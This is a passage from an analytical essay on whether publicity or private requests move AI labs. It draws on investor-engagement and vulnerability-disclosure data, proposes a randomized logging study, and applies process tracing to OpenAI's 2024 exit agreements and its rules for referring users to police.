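Differences in what counted as success explain only a little of the gap between 95% and 18%. Agreements are easier to get than finished changes, because a company can agree to something and then not do it. But at least 87% of TIAA-CREF's companies did act.

The two studies also count different things. Carleton and colleagues give success rates per company, while Dimson and colleagues give them per engagement, with about 3.5 engagements per company. If each engagement had an independent 18% chance of success, about half of the companies would have granted at least one request. Successes probably cluster at cooperative companies, so the real share would be lower, but still well above 18%.

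The rest of the gap probably comes from what the investors asked for and how much power they had. A board can adopt confidential voting at a single meeting, but making a factory cleaner may take years. Dimson and colleagues found that success was more likely when the company was more able to make the change. TIAA-CREF could also put its proposal to all the shareholders, and managers who expected to lose the vote had good reason to settle. The other investor had votes too, but many of its concerns were probably harder to turn into a proposal that other shareholders would support. It did better on environmental and social matters when it worked with other investors, which suggests that it often lacked enough power alone.

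Both cases could have become public. Shareholder votes are public, and Dimson and colleagues found that companies with reputational concerns were more likely to give way. This fits the idea that a company grants a private request when refusing would expose it to a larger loss. So these success rates can't show how often private requests would work if nobody could make them public.

The requests may also have been good for the companies. After a successful engagement, a company's shares outperformed those of similar-sized companies by 7.1%, while unsuccessful engagements were followed by no unusual return. Some of these companies may already have been improving and found it easier to agree. Either way, a request that makes a company more valuable is easier to grant than one that delays a lab's next model by two months.

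Selection bias can also affect which logs researchers get to see, because an investor whose letters had achieved nothing for ten years would be less keen to hand over its logs.

### Reports of software flaws

The reporting of software flaws is a closer parallel to the disputes at AI labs. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) privately first, and the date of publication is on record. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and from the security website SecurityFocus. It counted the release of a patch as success, and estimated that publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

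This is an effect on speed, and its apparent size depends on the deadline. Suppose that each day a vendor has a 1% chance of patching an unpublished flaw and a 2.5% chance of patching a published one. Publication then cuts the average wait from 100 days to 40. The table compares a flaw that stays private with one published on the day it is reported. The last column gives the probability that publicity was necessary for a patch by each deadline, assuming publicity never prevents a patch.

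| Days since the report | Patched if private | Patched if published | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 53% | 0.51 |
| 90 | 60% | 90% | 0.34 |
| 365 | 97% | Almost 100% | 0.03 |

In this example, publicity brings patches forward by two months on average, yet after a year it has added almost none.

The estimate by Arora and colleagues depends on adjusting for differences between flaws. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that reanalysed their data, plotted how long published and unpublished flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched. The raw plot does not support the popular belief that publication speeds vendors up. However, Arora and colleagues found that vendors respond faster to severe flaws, so if researchers were more willing to publish minor ones, vendors would have patched published flaws slowly for reasons unrelated to publicity. Adjusting for severity removes that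 bias, though other differences between the two groups could still bias the result.

Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It gives the vendor 90 days to fix each flaw and then publishes the details. From February 2015 until it changed its policy in November 2026, it also allowed 14 extra days if the vendor committed to releasing a fix in that time. The totals are in Google Project Zero (2019). Since mid-2025 the team has also kept a public log, which lists the vendor, product and date of each report soon after the team makes it, without technical details. The figures for 2025 and 2026 below come from Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* and *Reporting Transparency*.

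| When the team reported the flaws | Reports | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the next 14 days | Fixed later, not fixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) | 238 (12%) | 60 (3%) |
| June to December 2025 | 39 | 24 (62%) | 9 (23%) | 6 (15%) |
| January to early August 2026 | 46 | 37 (80%) | 3 (7%) | 6 (13%) |

The last row leaves out newer reports because their 90 days had not run out when the team updated the log on 3 November 2026. Including only the newer reports that vendors had already fixed would have made vendors look faster than they were.

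Most of these successes came before Google Project Zero had published any details, but every vendor knew exactly when publication would come. The dates alone could therefore make publicity look unnecessary. Project Zero thinks the successes were due to the deadline. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors decide when to publish. Many flaws took over six months to fix, and some were never fixed. One vendor later responded 40% faster, measured over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

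That comparison is plausible but not very rigorous. The team gives no totals for the earlier period, and vendors in general may have got better at patching over the same years. Project Zero also chose the two example vendors itself.

Of the 37 fixes that arrived within 90 days in the 2026 log, 15 came in the first 30 days, only seven in the next 39 days, and 15 between day 70 and day 90. Some vendors apparently fix flaws quickly whatever the deadline, while others finish shortly before it. But some companies release patches monthly and fix several flaws at once, so the 15 late fixes reflect fewer than 15 separate decisions.

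A success rate can also depend heavily on the rules. Up to July 2025, 95 of the 2,131 flaws reported by Project Zero had become public without a patch. Of those, 60 came after February 2015, which leaves 35 of the first 204, or 17%. The rate then fell to 3%. Almost all of the drop is due to the 14 extra days vendors were allowed, since they still missed the original 90-day deadline in 15% of the later cases.

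Five of the six flaws from the 2026 log that were still unfixed after 90 days were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. People who report flaws to their own employer evidently don't always get a faster fix, even with a fixed date for going public. That is a reason for caution when a lab says its own staff are best placed to get problems solved, although six flaws are too few to say much about Google in general.

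Deadlines can also speed up one fix by delaying another. Google Project Zero says some vendors have put its reports ahead of those from people who set no deadline. If that happens often, comparing reports with and without deadlines exaggerates the benefit of a deadline, because deadlines on some reports also delay fixes for the others.

A better test will be possible when Google Project Zero shortens its 90-day deadline. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets out a plan to cut the deadline to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Vendors fixed only 21 of the 46 flaws in the 2026 log within 60 days, and 15 within 30. If vendors mostly work to the deadline, then after the first cut a much larger share of fixes should arrive within 60 days. The comparison won't be perfect, because the deadline is being cut in response to changes that may also affect how fast vendors fix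 flaws. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Vendors may speed up because they fear attackers, or slow down because they have too many reports to handle.

### Twenty political prisoners

Diplomats often ask foreign governments in private to release prisoners, and outsiders rarely hear about it. Myrick and Weinstein, in *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, studied a public US government campaign to free 20 women held as political prisoners, counting release as success. They compared the 20 with women on a longer list that the State Department had considered for the campaign, and with other women imprisoned in the same countries at the time. Both comparisons suggested that the campaign was very effective.

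The longer list is useful because it includes the cases officials could have publicised but didn't. It doesn't remove selection bias completely, since officials may have chosen women whose release already looked likely. Twenty is also a small number, and governments can free several prisoners for a single reason.

These comparisons measure the effect of the whole campaign, which included private diplomacy. To find out what the publicity contributed, Myrick and Weinstein interviewed US officials and analysed media coverage. They found little evidence that the publicity had embarrassed the governments holding the women or led people abroad to put pressure on them. They concluded that it had its main effect in Washington, where officials who wanted to press for the releases had been deadlocked with colleagues who had other priorities. The public campaign broke the deadlock, and those officials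 could then use private talks and specific inducements to get the women out.

The interviews may have missed some embarrassment abroad, because American officials know more about arguments in Washington than about arguments in the governments holding the prisoners. But the explanation is plausible, and something similar could happen with AI labs. Suppose a state attorney general has known for months about a problem with a chatbot but has given it low priority. After a newspaper reports the problem, her office privately asks the lab to fix it, and the lab does. The publicity was necessary because it prompted the attorney general to act, but the lab was responding to her private request. A campaigner who concluded that the lab was sensitive to embarrassment might waste the next campaign on a problem that no regulator could act on.

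### What carries over to AI labs

These records make it hard to believe that private requests almost never work. Even in the log that Dimson and colleagues studied, 18% of engagements succeeded. But neither 18% nor 95% is a sensible guess for labs. OpenAI, for example, adopted about half of METR's invited advice on gpt-oss-120b.

Investors can vote against directors, a formal power that most people who object to a lab's plans lack. A safety researcher can instead resign, and an outside tester can decline the next contract. Investors can also wait, but if a request to a lab takes a year and a half to succeed, the lab may well have replaced the model it was about. The speed of private pressure therefore probably matters more at AI labs than at the companies that Dimson and colleagues studied.

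A software vendor usually agrees that a flaw is bad, and anyone can check whether the patch works. Some requests to labs are similar, including requests to fix the weaknesses that government testers found in ChatGPT Agent. A request to delay a launch or publish a policy is different because the lab may think the change is a mistake, and the two sides may disagree afterwards about whether the lab made the change. OpenAI and METR, for example, disagreed when they counted the adopted recommendations.

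Even a software flaw can go unfixed without anyone having refused to fix it. Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. Many of the reports were recent. Techzine attributed an equally low rate earlier in the year to a shortage of people to check and fix the flaws, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. A log of requests to labs would need to separate those that were refused, those still pending and those nobody has read, because they call for different responses. Publicity might change a lab's mind or get it to hire more staff, but it can't help an overworked team get through its existing requests any faster.

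There are also very few labs. Dimson and colleagues studied 613 companies, so one stubborn chief executive made little difference to their results. At a single lab, the same few executives may decide every important request, and if one of them changed their mind, a year of refusals could become a year of agreements. A hundred requests to one lab therefore provide much less information than one request to each of a hundred companies.

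### A study that campaigners and labs could run

Campaigners, outside testers and labs could measure the effect of publicity directly by keeping their own logs. Before sending each request, the sender would record the date, the lab, the exact change requested and what would count as granting it in full or in part. The sender would also estimate how hard the request would be to grant and how likely the lab was to agree, so that nobody could later dismiss a granted request as easy.

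An independent custodian, such as a university, would number the entries consecutively and seal them. It could seal each entry by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. The numbering would make it obvious if a campaign group later left out its failures. The custodian could also announce within a week that a request existed, naming the lab but not the subject. Project Zero does something similar, and Willis (2025) argues that announcing a report without technical details gives attackers no real help. But even this announcement would be mild publicity, so the custodian would have to announce every request or none.

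Within a few days of receiving a request, the lab should also have a chance to deposit, under seal, any existing plan for the same change, with the date and the name of the person responsible. If the lab later said that the work was already underway, the custodian could open the file and check. A lab might deposit vague plans for everything, so a plan should count only if it meets the definition of success that the requester has already written down.

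Everyone would agree in advance on when each request becomes public. The best way to separate the effect of publicity from other influences is to choose that date at random. For example, the custodian could randomly assign a third of the requests to be published after 30 days, a third after 120 days, and a third after a year. The three groups would then be similar on average in how difficult the requests were, who was asking and how annoyed they were. Assigning the dates separately within each lab would prevent one unusually cooperative lab from distorting the comparison.

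If publicity only makes labs act sooner, the 30-day group would be ahead in the fourth month, but the one-year group would catch up by the end of the year. If the gap were still there just before the one-year requests became public, publicity would have won changes that private pressure had not. A rush of agreements just before day 30 would suggest that the approaching date caused much of the effect. To find out whether publicity wins larger changes, a panel could rate the size of each request before anyone knew the outcome.

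The custodian should publish every request on its assigned date, whether or not the lab has agreed to it. Project Zero has moved to a similar rule, which Silvanovich says avoids negotiations over whether a vendor has really fixed a flaw. A fixed date also keeps labs from delaying publication by saying they are still considering a request, as they would learn to do if a refusal led to immediate publication. The lab can still choose to fix the problem before the request is published.

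To have the standard 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60%, the study would need about 100 requests in each of the two groups being compared. For a difference between 40% and 50%, it would need nearly 400 in each. These figures hold only if every decision is independent, which won't be true when a few executives make most of them. A dozen reviews the size of METR's would provide about 200 requests in total. A study could probably detect a large effect of publicity within a few years but miss a modest one.

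Random dates would be wrong for some requests. Nobody should keep quiet for a year about a serious danger to users because the custodian drew a late date, or publish instructions for attacking a system before the lab has had time to repair it. Project Zero waits only seven days when criminals are already exploiting a flaw, and it records its rare exceptions publicly. The study could likewise log urgent or hazardous requests but leave them out of the random assignment. It should include the others only if the person asking would accept any of the three dates.

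Few employees could accept them, since publication might reveal who had complained and get that person fired. The study could log employees' requests and report only totals, but this would show little about how much publicity would help an employee. The results would apply mainly to testers and campaigners.

Labs might also grant many small requests to improve their totals, which rating requests by size would expose. Or they might behave better because they knew someone was counting. That effect is harder to deal with, but it may not bother people who care more about safety than about accurate statistics.

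Labs know how to keep such records. Anthropic's dashboard of software flaws logs private requests, with totals and publication dates, but these are requests that Anthropic makes to others. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally excludes flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic, which fall under a separate policy.

Campaigners could start without a lab's permission. A group could number and seal its own requests, set its own dates and publish the results, but it would have no sealed plans from the lab to compare them with. Publishing failures would be uncomfortable for a group that raises money by announcing victories, so funders may have to insist on it.

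## What leaked documents and former employees can establish

Nobody kept a log of that kind in 2024, when OpenAI was in dispute with its departing staff. Outsiders have some leaked contracts, part of a leaked message from an executive, and the accounts of people who left. Process tracing is a method for using fragments like these to work out why a single event happened. Researchers take rival explanations, ask what evidence each should have left, and look for it.

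Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. If the ratio is 1, the evidence favors neither explanation, however shocking it is.

### Four tests

Stephen Van Evera named four tests that political scientists use to sort evidence. Suppose a newspaper exposes a clause in a lab's contracts, the lab drops it, and outsiders want to know whether the lab was already planning to do so.

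A straw-in-the-wind test gives weak evidence whether it passes or fails. For example, if a manager had complained about the clause a few months earlier, it would be slightly more likely that a plan existed.

A hoop test is one that a true explanation almost has to pass. If the lab was planning the change before the story, somebody there must have known about the clause by then. Evidence that nobody knew would nearly rule out this explanation. Finding that somebody did know would support it only slightly, because plenty of managers know about clauses they have no intention of changing.

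A smoking gun is evidence that would rarely exist unless the explanation were true, such as a draft of the new contract dated a week before the story. Finding one nearly settles the question, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence against the explanation, since a real plan may leave nothing outsiders can see.

Doubly decisive evidence settles the question either way. The complete minutes of the committee that approves the lab's contracts might do this, whether or not they record the decision.

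The table gives invented figures for each test. A ratio above 1 favours the explanation, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if a search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 |
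| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

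Five days later Vox published a second report by the same journalist, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The dates below come mainly from these two reports. The dates of the staff meeting and the memo come from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) and *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

| Date | Event |
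|---|---|
| 2019 | The threat to vested equity enters OpenAI's exit papers, according to Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. |
| 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman signs the incorporation documents of the company that holds staff equity. Several clauses let OpenAI take equity back from former employees. |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigns and refuses to sign the exit agreement. |
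| 17 May 2024 | Vox publishes its first report. OpenAI then replies that it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never will for refusing to sign. |
| 18 May | Altman apologises on X. He says that he didn't know about the provision and that a team has been fixing the exit paperwork for about a month. |
| 18–22 May | Kwon tells staff that the team "did catch this ~month ago". Somebody leaks the message to Vox. |
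| 22 May | Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answer questions at a staff meeting. Vox publishes the signed documents. OpenAI says it will drop the ban on criticism and release former staff from it. |
| 23 May | OpenAI sends former staff a memo confirming that it will not cancel their equity. |

OpenAI has also given a slightly different account, in which it noticed the problem in February and began updating the paperwork in April. On either account, it kept using the old terms for a while, since they were still in exit papers dated 29 April. Lawyers can take weeks to replace a contract, so this doesn't refute the claim that a fix was under way, but a company worried about the threat could have stopped making it in an afternoon.

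### What departing employees had objected to

Kokotajlo's private objection is the best documented. In a public statement reprinted in *OpenAI #8*, a newsletter post by thezvi, he wrote that he had refused on ethical grounds to sign and that OpenAI had accepted his refusal. He expected to lose his equity within 60 days. Time reports that the equity was worth about $2 million. In a forum thread started by simeon_c, he estimated that it would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth.

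Vox describes three other cases without naming anyone. In the spring of 2024, one employee asked for another week to review the documents, and OpenAI answered that it required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing could affect the employee's equity and that "we're just doing things by the book". A third refused to sign the first version and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him that people who didn't sign could not take part in future share sales. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so he might have kept the equity without being able to sell it.

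These people mostly asked for more time, or to leave without signing. Kokotajlo objected to the policy itself, but there is no record that he asked OpenAI to abolish it for everyone. The case therefore doesn't clearly show a lab refusing a request in private and then granting the same request in public. OpenAI even let Kokotajlo leave without signing, which in a narrow sense was what he had asked for, though he believed it would cost him an enormous amount. It is also unclear whether any of the objections reached Altman.

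Kwon's "~month ago" falls at about the time Kokotajlo resigned, so Kokotajlo's refusal may have led the team to notice the provision. In that case, private pressure prompted the work that OpenAI cites as proof that it didn't need publicity. No executive has said what prompted the discovery. If February is the correct date, Kokotajlo's resignation in April can't have been the cause, though somebody else's objection could have been.

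### Which changes the earlier plan covered

That May, OpenAI promised not to take anyone's vested equity, removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit paperwork, and released most former employees from the ban. A real plan from April could explain one of these changes without explaining the others.

If the plan covered any provision, it was probably the threat to equity, which was the subject of Kwon's message. OpenAI maintained that nothing had changed, since it had never taken anyone's equity. When Piper asked whether its promise was a new policy, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." Her sources close to the company understood the promise as a change.

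The promise also left OpenAI with a good deal of power over former staff, because it could still decide who took part in share sales. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it didn't expect this to change, but this fell short of a commitment. According to a CNBC report that thezvi quotes, former employees could sell at most $2 million of shares in at least two of these sales, while current employees could sell $10 million. One former employee wrote to the company in late May to ask whether it would exclude anyone in future, and had received no answer when CNBC published its story. By then, despite two Vox reports and an apology from its chief executive, OpenAI had not yet guaranteed former employees access to the sales.

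The ban on criticism is harder to judge. Altman said the team was "already in the process of fixing the standard exit paperwork", which could mean removing the ban or only the threat that enforced it. His post was about the threat. When OpenAI announced on 22 May that it was dropping the ban as well, it said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". If it had already spent a month removing the ban, it would probably have said so in that apology. OpenAI may well have planned in April to keep the ban but stop tying it to equity.

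There is almost no sign that OpenAI had an earlier plan to release former employees from their agreements. On 18 May Altman said that anyone worried about an old agreement could contact him and he would fix it. Four days later OpenAI was promising to contact former staff itself and release them unless it had also agreed not to criticise them. If OpenAI had planned this in April, Altman had good reason to say so in his 18 May post, which explained what the company was already doing. His silence means the hypothesis of an earlier plan comes close to failing a hoop test. Kwon said on 22 May that OpenAI had been "working to fix this as quickly as possible", but that is too vague to show when it decided to release anyone.

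The case for publicity is therefore strongest for the release of former staff from their agreements, at least for its happening by the end of May. But publicity did not act alone. Vox's sources described a firestorm inside OpenAI after the first report, and executives faced employees at a meeting on the day they announced the release. Some of the pressure that moved them may have come privately from staff who learned about the agreements from the news.

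### How much a statement is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 25% chance that OpenAI was already fixing its exit papers before 17 May. A company with a fix under way might say so 90% of the time, and a company without one might still claim it 40% of the time. The 40% is lower than the 60% used earlier for a bare claim that work was under way, because Altman gave a rough date, which his own staff could have contradicted. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, which raises the outsider's odds from 1:3 to 0.75:1 and the probability from 25% to 43%.

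Suppose somebody with access to OpenAI's files looks for a draft of the new papers dated before 17 May. If a fix was under way, the chance of finding one might be only 50%, since the work may not have reached the drafting stage. If no fix was under way, the chance might still be 2%, because a lawyer could have written a draft that nobody meant to use.

| Evidence | Probability if a fix was under way | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | An outsider at 25% moves to |
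|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's statement | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 43% |
| A dated draft | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 89% |

The draft is much stronger evidence of a real plan than a claim to be working on the problem. A company with a real plan is less likely to have a draft than to make that claim, but a company without a plan would often make the claim and hardly ever have a draft.

No draft has appeared in public. If a full search of OpenAI's files had found none, the ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.5, and the outsider's estimate would fall from 25% to about 15%. But nobody outside OpenAI has made such a search. If a draft had only a one in ten chance of reaching the public, its absence should lower the estimate only to 24%. The absence probably deserves a little more weight than that, because OpenAI could have released a draft itself while Vox was questioning its account.

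Kwon's message adds little to Altman's post. Both came from OpenAI's leaders in the same week, and both men may have been repeating what the same lawyer had told them. Multiplying 2.25 by 2.25 gives about 5, which would raise the outsider's estimate to 63%, but that calculation requires the two statements to be independent.

Even a genuine draft would be evidence only of its own contents. If it removed the threat to equity, outsiders could learn almost nothing from it about whether OpenAI meant to release former staff. They also couldn't tell when, if ever, OpenAI would have started using the new papers.

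### Signatures

The signatures were the most damaging part of Vox's second report. Kwon had signed a letter that plainly told departing employees they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Lightcap had signed the secret agreement. All three signatures on the holding company's incorporation documents were Altman's.

This makes it harder to believe that OpenAI's leaders knew nothing about the provision. It isn't proof, because a chief executive may sign incorporation documents without reading every clause. Kwon's signature is harder to explain that way, since the condition in his letter was easy to understand. There is also some testimony about what Altman knew. Fortune (2025) reported that 12 former OpenAI employees had asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, declared that Altman had lied to staff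 about what he knew of the agreements. The judge rejected the brief because its factual claims did not help with the legal questions then before her, so the accusation was not tested.

Evidence of what the leaders knew doesn't establish why they acted in May 2024. Altman could have known about the provision for years and approved a fix in April, or he could have learned about it from Vox and acted out of embarrassment. A signature from 2023 is about equally likely in both cases, so it is little help in determining whether the change came from an earlier plan or from publicity.

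Whether Altman knew about the provision bears on how publicity might have worked. If he didn't know, the Vox report gave him information, and an email from Kokotajlo explaining the provision might have had the same effect. If he did know, he learned nothing new about the contracts from the report, and the change must have come from what other people now knew. The signatures are modest evidence that he knew. They don't prove that OpenAI changed only because it was caught, though many readers thought they did and the conclusion may be true.

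Leaked documents are excellent evidence of what a contract contained, and nobody disputes the wording that Vox published. But leakers can pass on only what they have. Former employees had the papers and emails that OpenAI had sent them, but not lawyers' drafts or records of meetings between executives, which are the documents most likely to reveal a plan. Someone who leaks to expose a company also has little reason to include a memo that makes it look better.

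### What former employees know

Former employees can report private conversations. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that in 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, has given a more detailed account, summarised by thezvi. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo about weak security and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He says human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it, and later told him the memo was why the company was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI's main stated reason was that he had leaked information. Some of this could be checked, since an official warning normally leaves a written record.

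People who have left may not know why the lab changed. Kokotajlo wrote in June 2024 that OpenAI had "only course-corrected under public pressure". He is a reliable source on his own refusal, but he resigned in April and the executives made their decisions in May, so his view of their reasons rests largely on the same public events everyone else saw. His claim is a reasonable inference, but it is easy to mistake for inside knowledge.

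Current employees don't always know more. A researcher may attend the meeting where colleagues discuss a problem but not the one where executives decide what to do. She might honestly report that the company ignored her, when someone had approved a fix without telling her. She might also mistakenly report that a fix is coming, if her manager said so just to end the conversation.

The people who leave and speak are also a selected group, because those who got what they wanted tend to stay and say nothing. The open letter of June 2024 asking labs to protect staff who warn about risks had 13 signatories, 11 of whom worked or had worked at OpenAI. The four who still worked there signed anonymously. As thezvi notes, the 11 were a small percentage of everyone who had worked at OpenAI. Signing didn't always reflect a grievance. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed under his own name and wrote that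 he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers.

Money can bias testimony in either direction, so readers should ask which answer would benefit a witness financially. Markov worked for a competitor, which may benefit if people distrust OpenAI. But former employees who still own OpenAI equity lose money if their criticism harms the company.

### Missing witnesses

Agreements that forbid criticism also bias the testimony. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, argues that the company had prevented hundreds of former employees from ever criticising it, and had kept most other people from finding out. Suppose 100 people leave a lab and half of them think it ignored their concerns. If 48 of those 50 sign such an agreement, outsiders can hear from two critics and 50 people with no complaint. This counteracts the usual tendency for discontented people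 to speak up more than others.

OpenAI's agreement was also secret, so an employee who had protested about the terms, lost the argument and then signed could not tell anyone about it. Outsiders don't know how many people did this before April 2024, so they cannot tell how often private objections to the agreement failed.

Not every former employee spoke up after OpenAI lifted its ban on criticism. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked there in 2017, received an email releasing him from the ban but noticed that he was still bound not to reveal that the ban had existed, so he asked for permission before mentioning it. Others may have kept quiet for the same reason. In some emails, OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which a cautious person might not want to rely on.

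Beth Barnes of METR had also signed the agreement, and she doesn't recall fear of losing money ever affecting what she said about OpenAI. She believes other things do more to discourage criticism of labs, including confidentiality agreements, researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts, and a lab's informal power to make life harder for a critic's colleagues. If she is right, a former employee's silence after May 2024 is still poor evidence that the employee was satisfied.

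### When testimony deserves more weight

Several accounts are much stronger evidence than one if they are independent. If three witnesses give independent accounts, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 8. If all three heard the story from the same colleague, the combined ratio is still about 2.

Some forum commenters doubted that OpenAI was releasing many former employees, because so few had confirmed it publicly. In a comment that thezvi reprints, Piper wrote that she had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and that all of them later told her OpenAI had released them. If OpenAI had released a random half of its former staff, the chance that all six would be released was one in 64. Piper had found these people before anyone knew the outcome, so she hadn't selected them for having been released. OpenAI might also have been least eager to release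 them, because they were willing to talk to a reporter.

Statements that harm the speaker deserve more weight than those that help him. In his apology, Altman admitted that the provision existed and that OpenAI should never have had it, which is easy to believe because it was embarrassing. He also said that he hadn't known about it and that a fix was already on the way, but both claims helped him. Kwon's message was also mixed. He took responsibility for how long the provision had lasted, and his statement that the team had caught it a month earlier made the company look more diligent. But that statement also implied that OpenAI had known for weeks without telling the people it was still threatening. The message wasn't necessarily candid just because it leaked. Kwon was writing to angry staff just after a major leak, and he probably expected reporters to read it.

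Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified against his financial interest when Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026. He confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026), even though he put his own stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). But he had helped to remove Altman in 2023 and might have wanted to justify that. He then signed a letter supporting Altman's return, which he testified was to keep the company from being destroyed, so anyone who took the letter at the time as a sign that he trusted Altman would have misunderstood him.

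Musk's lawyer told the court that Sutskever, former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had all testified that Altman lied to them or misled them, according to The Mendocino Voice. Altman said he disagreed with them. The four accounts aren't fully independent, because Sutskever addressed his memo to the board that included Toner and McCauley. They also mainly concern Altman's general honesty, not the exit agreements.

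The four witnesses' accounts still affect how much Altman's statement should be trusted. Someone who believes them might raise their estimate of the chance that he would claim a fix was under way when it wasn't, from 40% to 60%. The likelihood ratio of his statement then falls from 2.25 to 1.5, and an outsider who began with a 25% belief that a fix was under way should rise only to 33%.

The verdict doesn't settle whether to believe them. The judge had said that the trial came down to whom the jurors believed, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) noted after two weeks that no decisive document had appeared. But OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk had sued too late, and jurors could have accepted that argument whatever they thought of Altman's honesty. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI within two hours.

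## What the order of events can establish

Outsiders rarely see the minutes of the meeting where a lab decided to change something. But they usually know when a newspaper published its story and when the lab announced the change, so critics and labs both argue from those dates.

### Rules for reading dates

A news story can't have caused a decision that a lab made before the story appeared, unless the lab expected the story. Labs often do, because reporters ask for comment before they publish. An executive who hears that former staff are talking to a newspaper may drop an embarrassing contract term before the story runs. The relevant date is therefore the day the lab first thought exposure was likely, which outsiders seldom know.

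An announcement shows only the latest date by which the lab must have decided. A lab that announces a rule on a Thursday may have settled on it the day before or the previous autumn. Companies also sometimes announce the same thing more than once, and anyone who starts from the second announcement may credit the change to an event that came after the first.

The speed of a change can also suggest whether a lab began work before a story appeared. Suppose a lab normally needs eight weeks to change a rule, to allow for legal review and staff training. If a new rule takes effect five days after a story, the lab either started earlier or skipped some steps in an emergency. Work that started earlier tends to be complete, including minor details nobody had asked for, while an emergency fix often needs repairs within weeks. But some changes, such as making a promise, need hardly any time. OpenAI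 could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day because it still had the previous version.

A change can easily follow a bad news story by coincidence. If a lab has one such story a month, nearly half of its changes will fall within two weeks after a story even if the stories have no effect. Timing is much better evidence when the change closely matches the subject of the story and the lab rarely makes changes of that kind.

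### OpenAI's rules on telling the police

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the dead were children. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for breaking its rules on violence but had not told the police.

In June 2025, Van Rootselaar described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed what she had written, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI decided that her activity did not meet its standard for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The Wall Street Journal revealed the debate, and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises its report.

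O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's actions in a letter to the Canadian government. The dates below come from her letter, OpenAI's posts and press reports, including Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

| Date | Event |
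|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's automated system flags the account. Some staff urge a referral. OpenAI bans the account without one. |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes a description of when it may refer users to the police. |
| 10 February 2026 | The shooting. OpenAI contacts the police after learning of it. |
| 20–21 February | The Journal reports the argument of the previous June. |
| 23 February | Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summons OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. |
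| 24 February | OpenAI meets four ministers, who say afterwards that they are disappointed and expect concrete actions within days. |
| 26 February | OpenAI sends the letter. |
| 4 March | Solomon and Sam Altman hold a video call. |
| 28 April | OpenAI publishes a longer account of its referral rules. |

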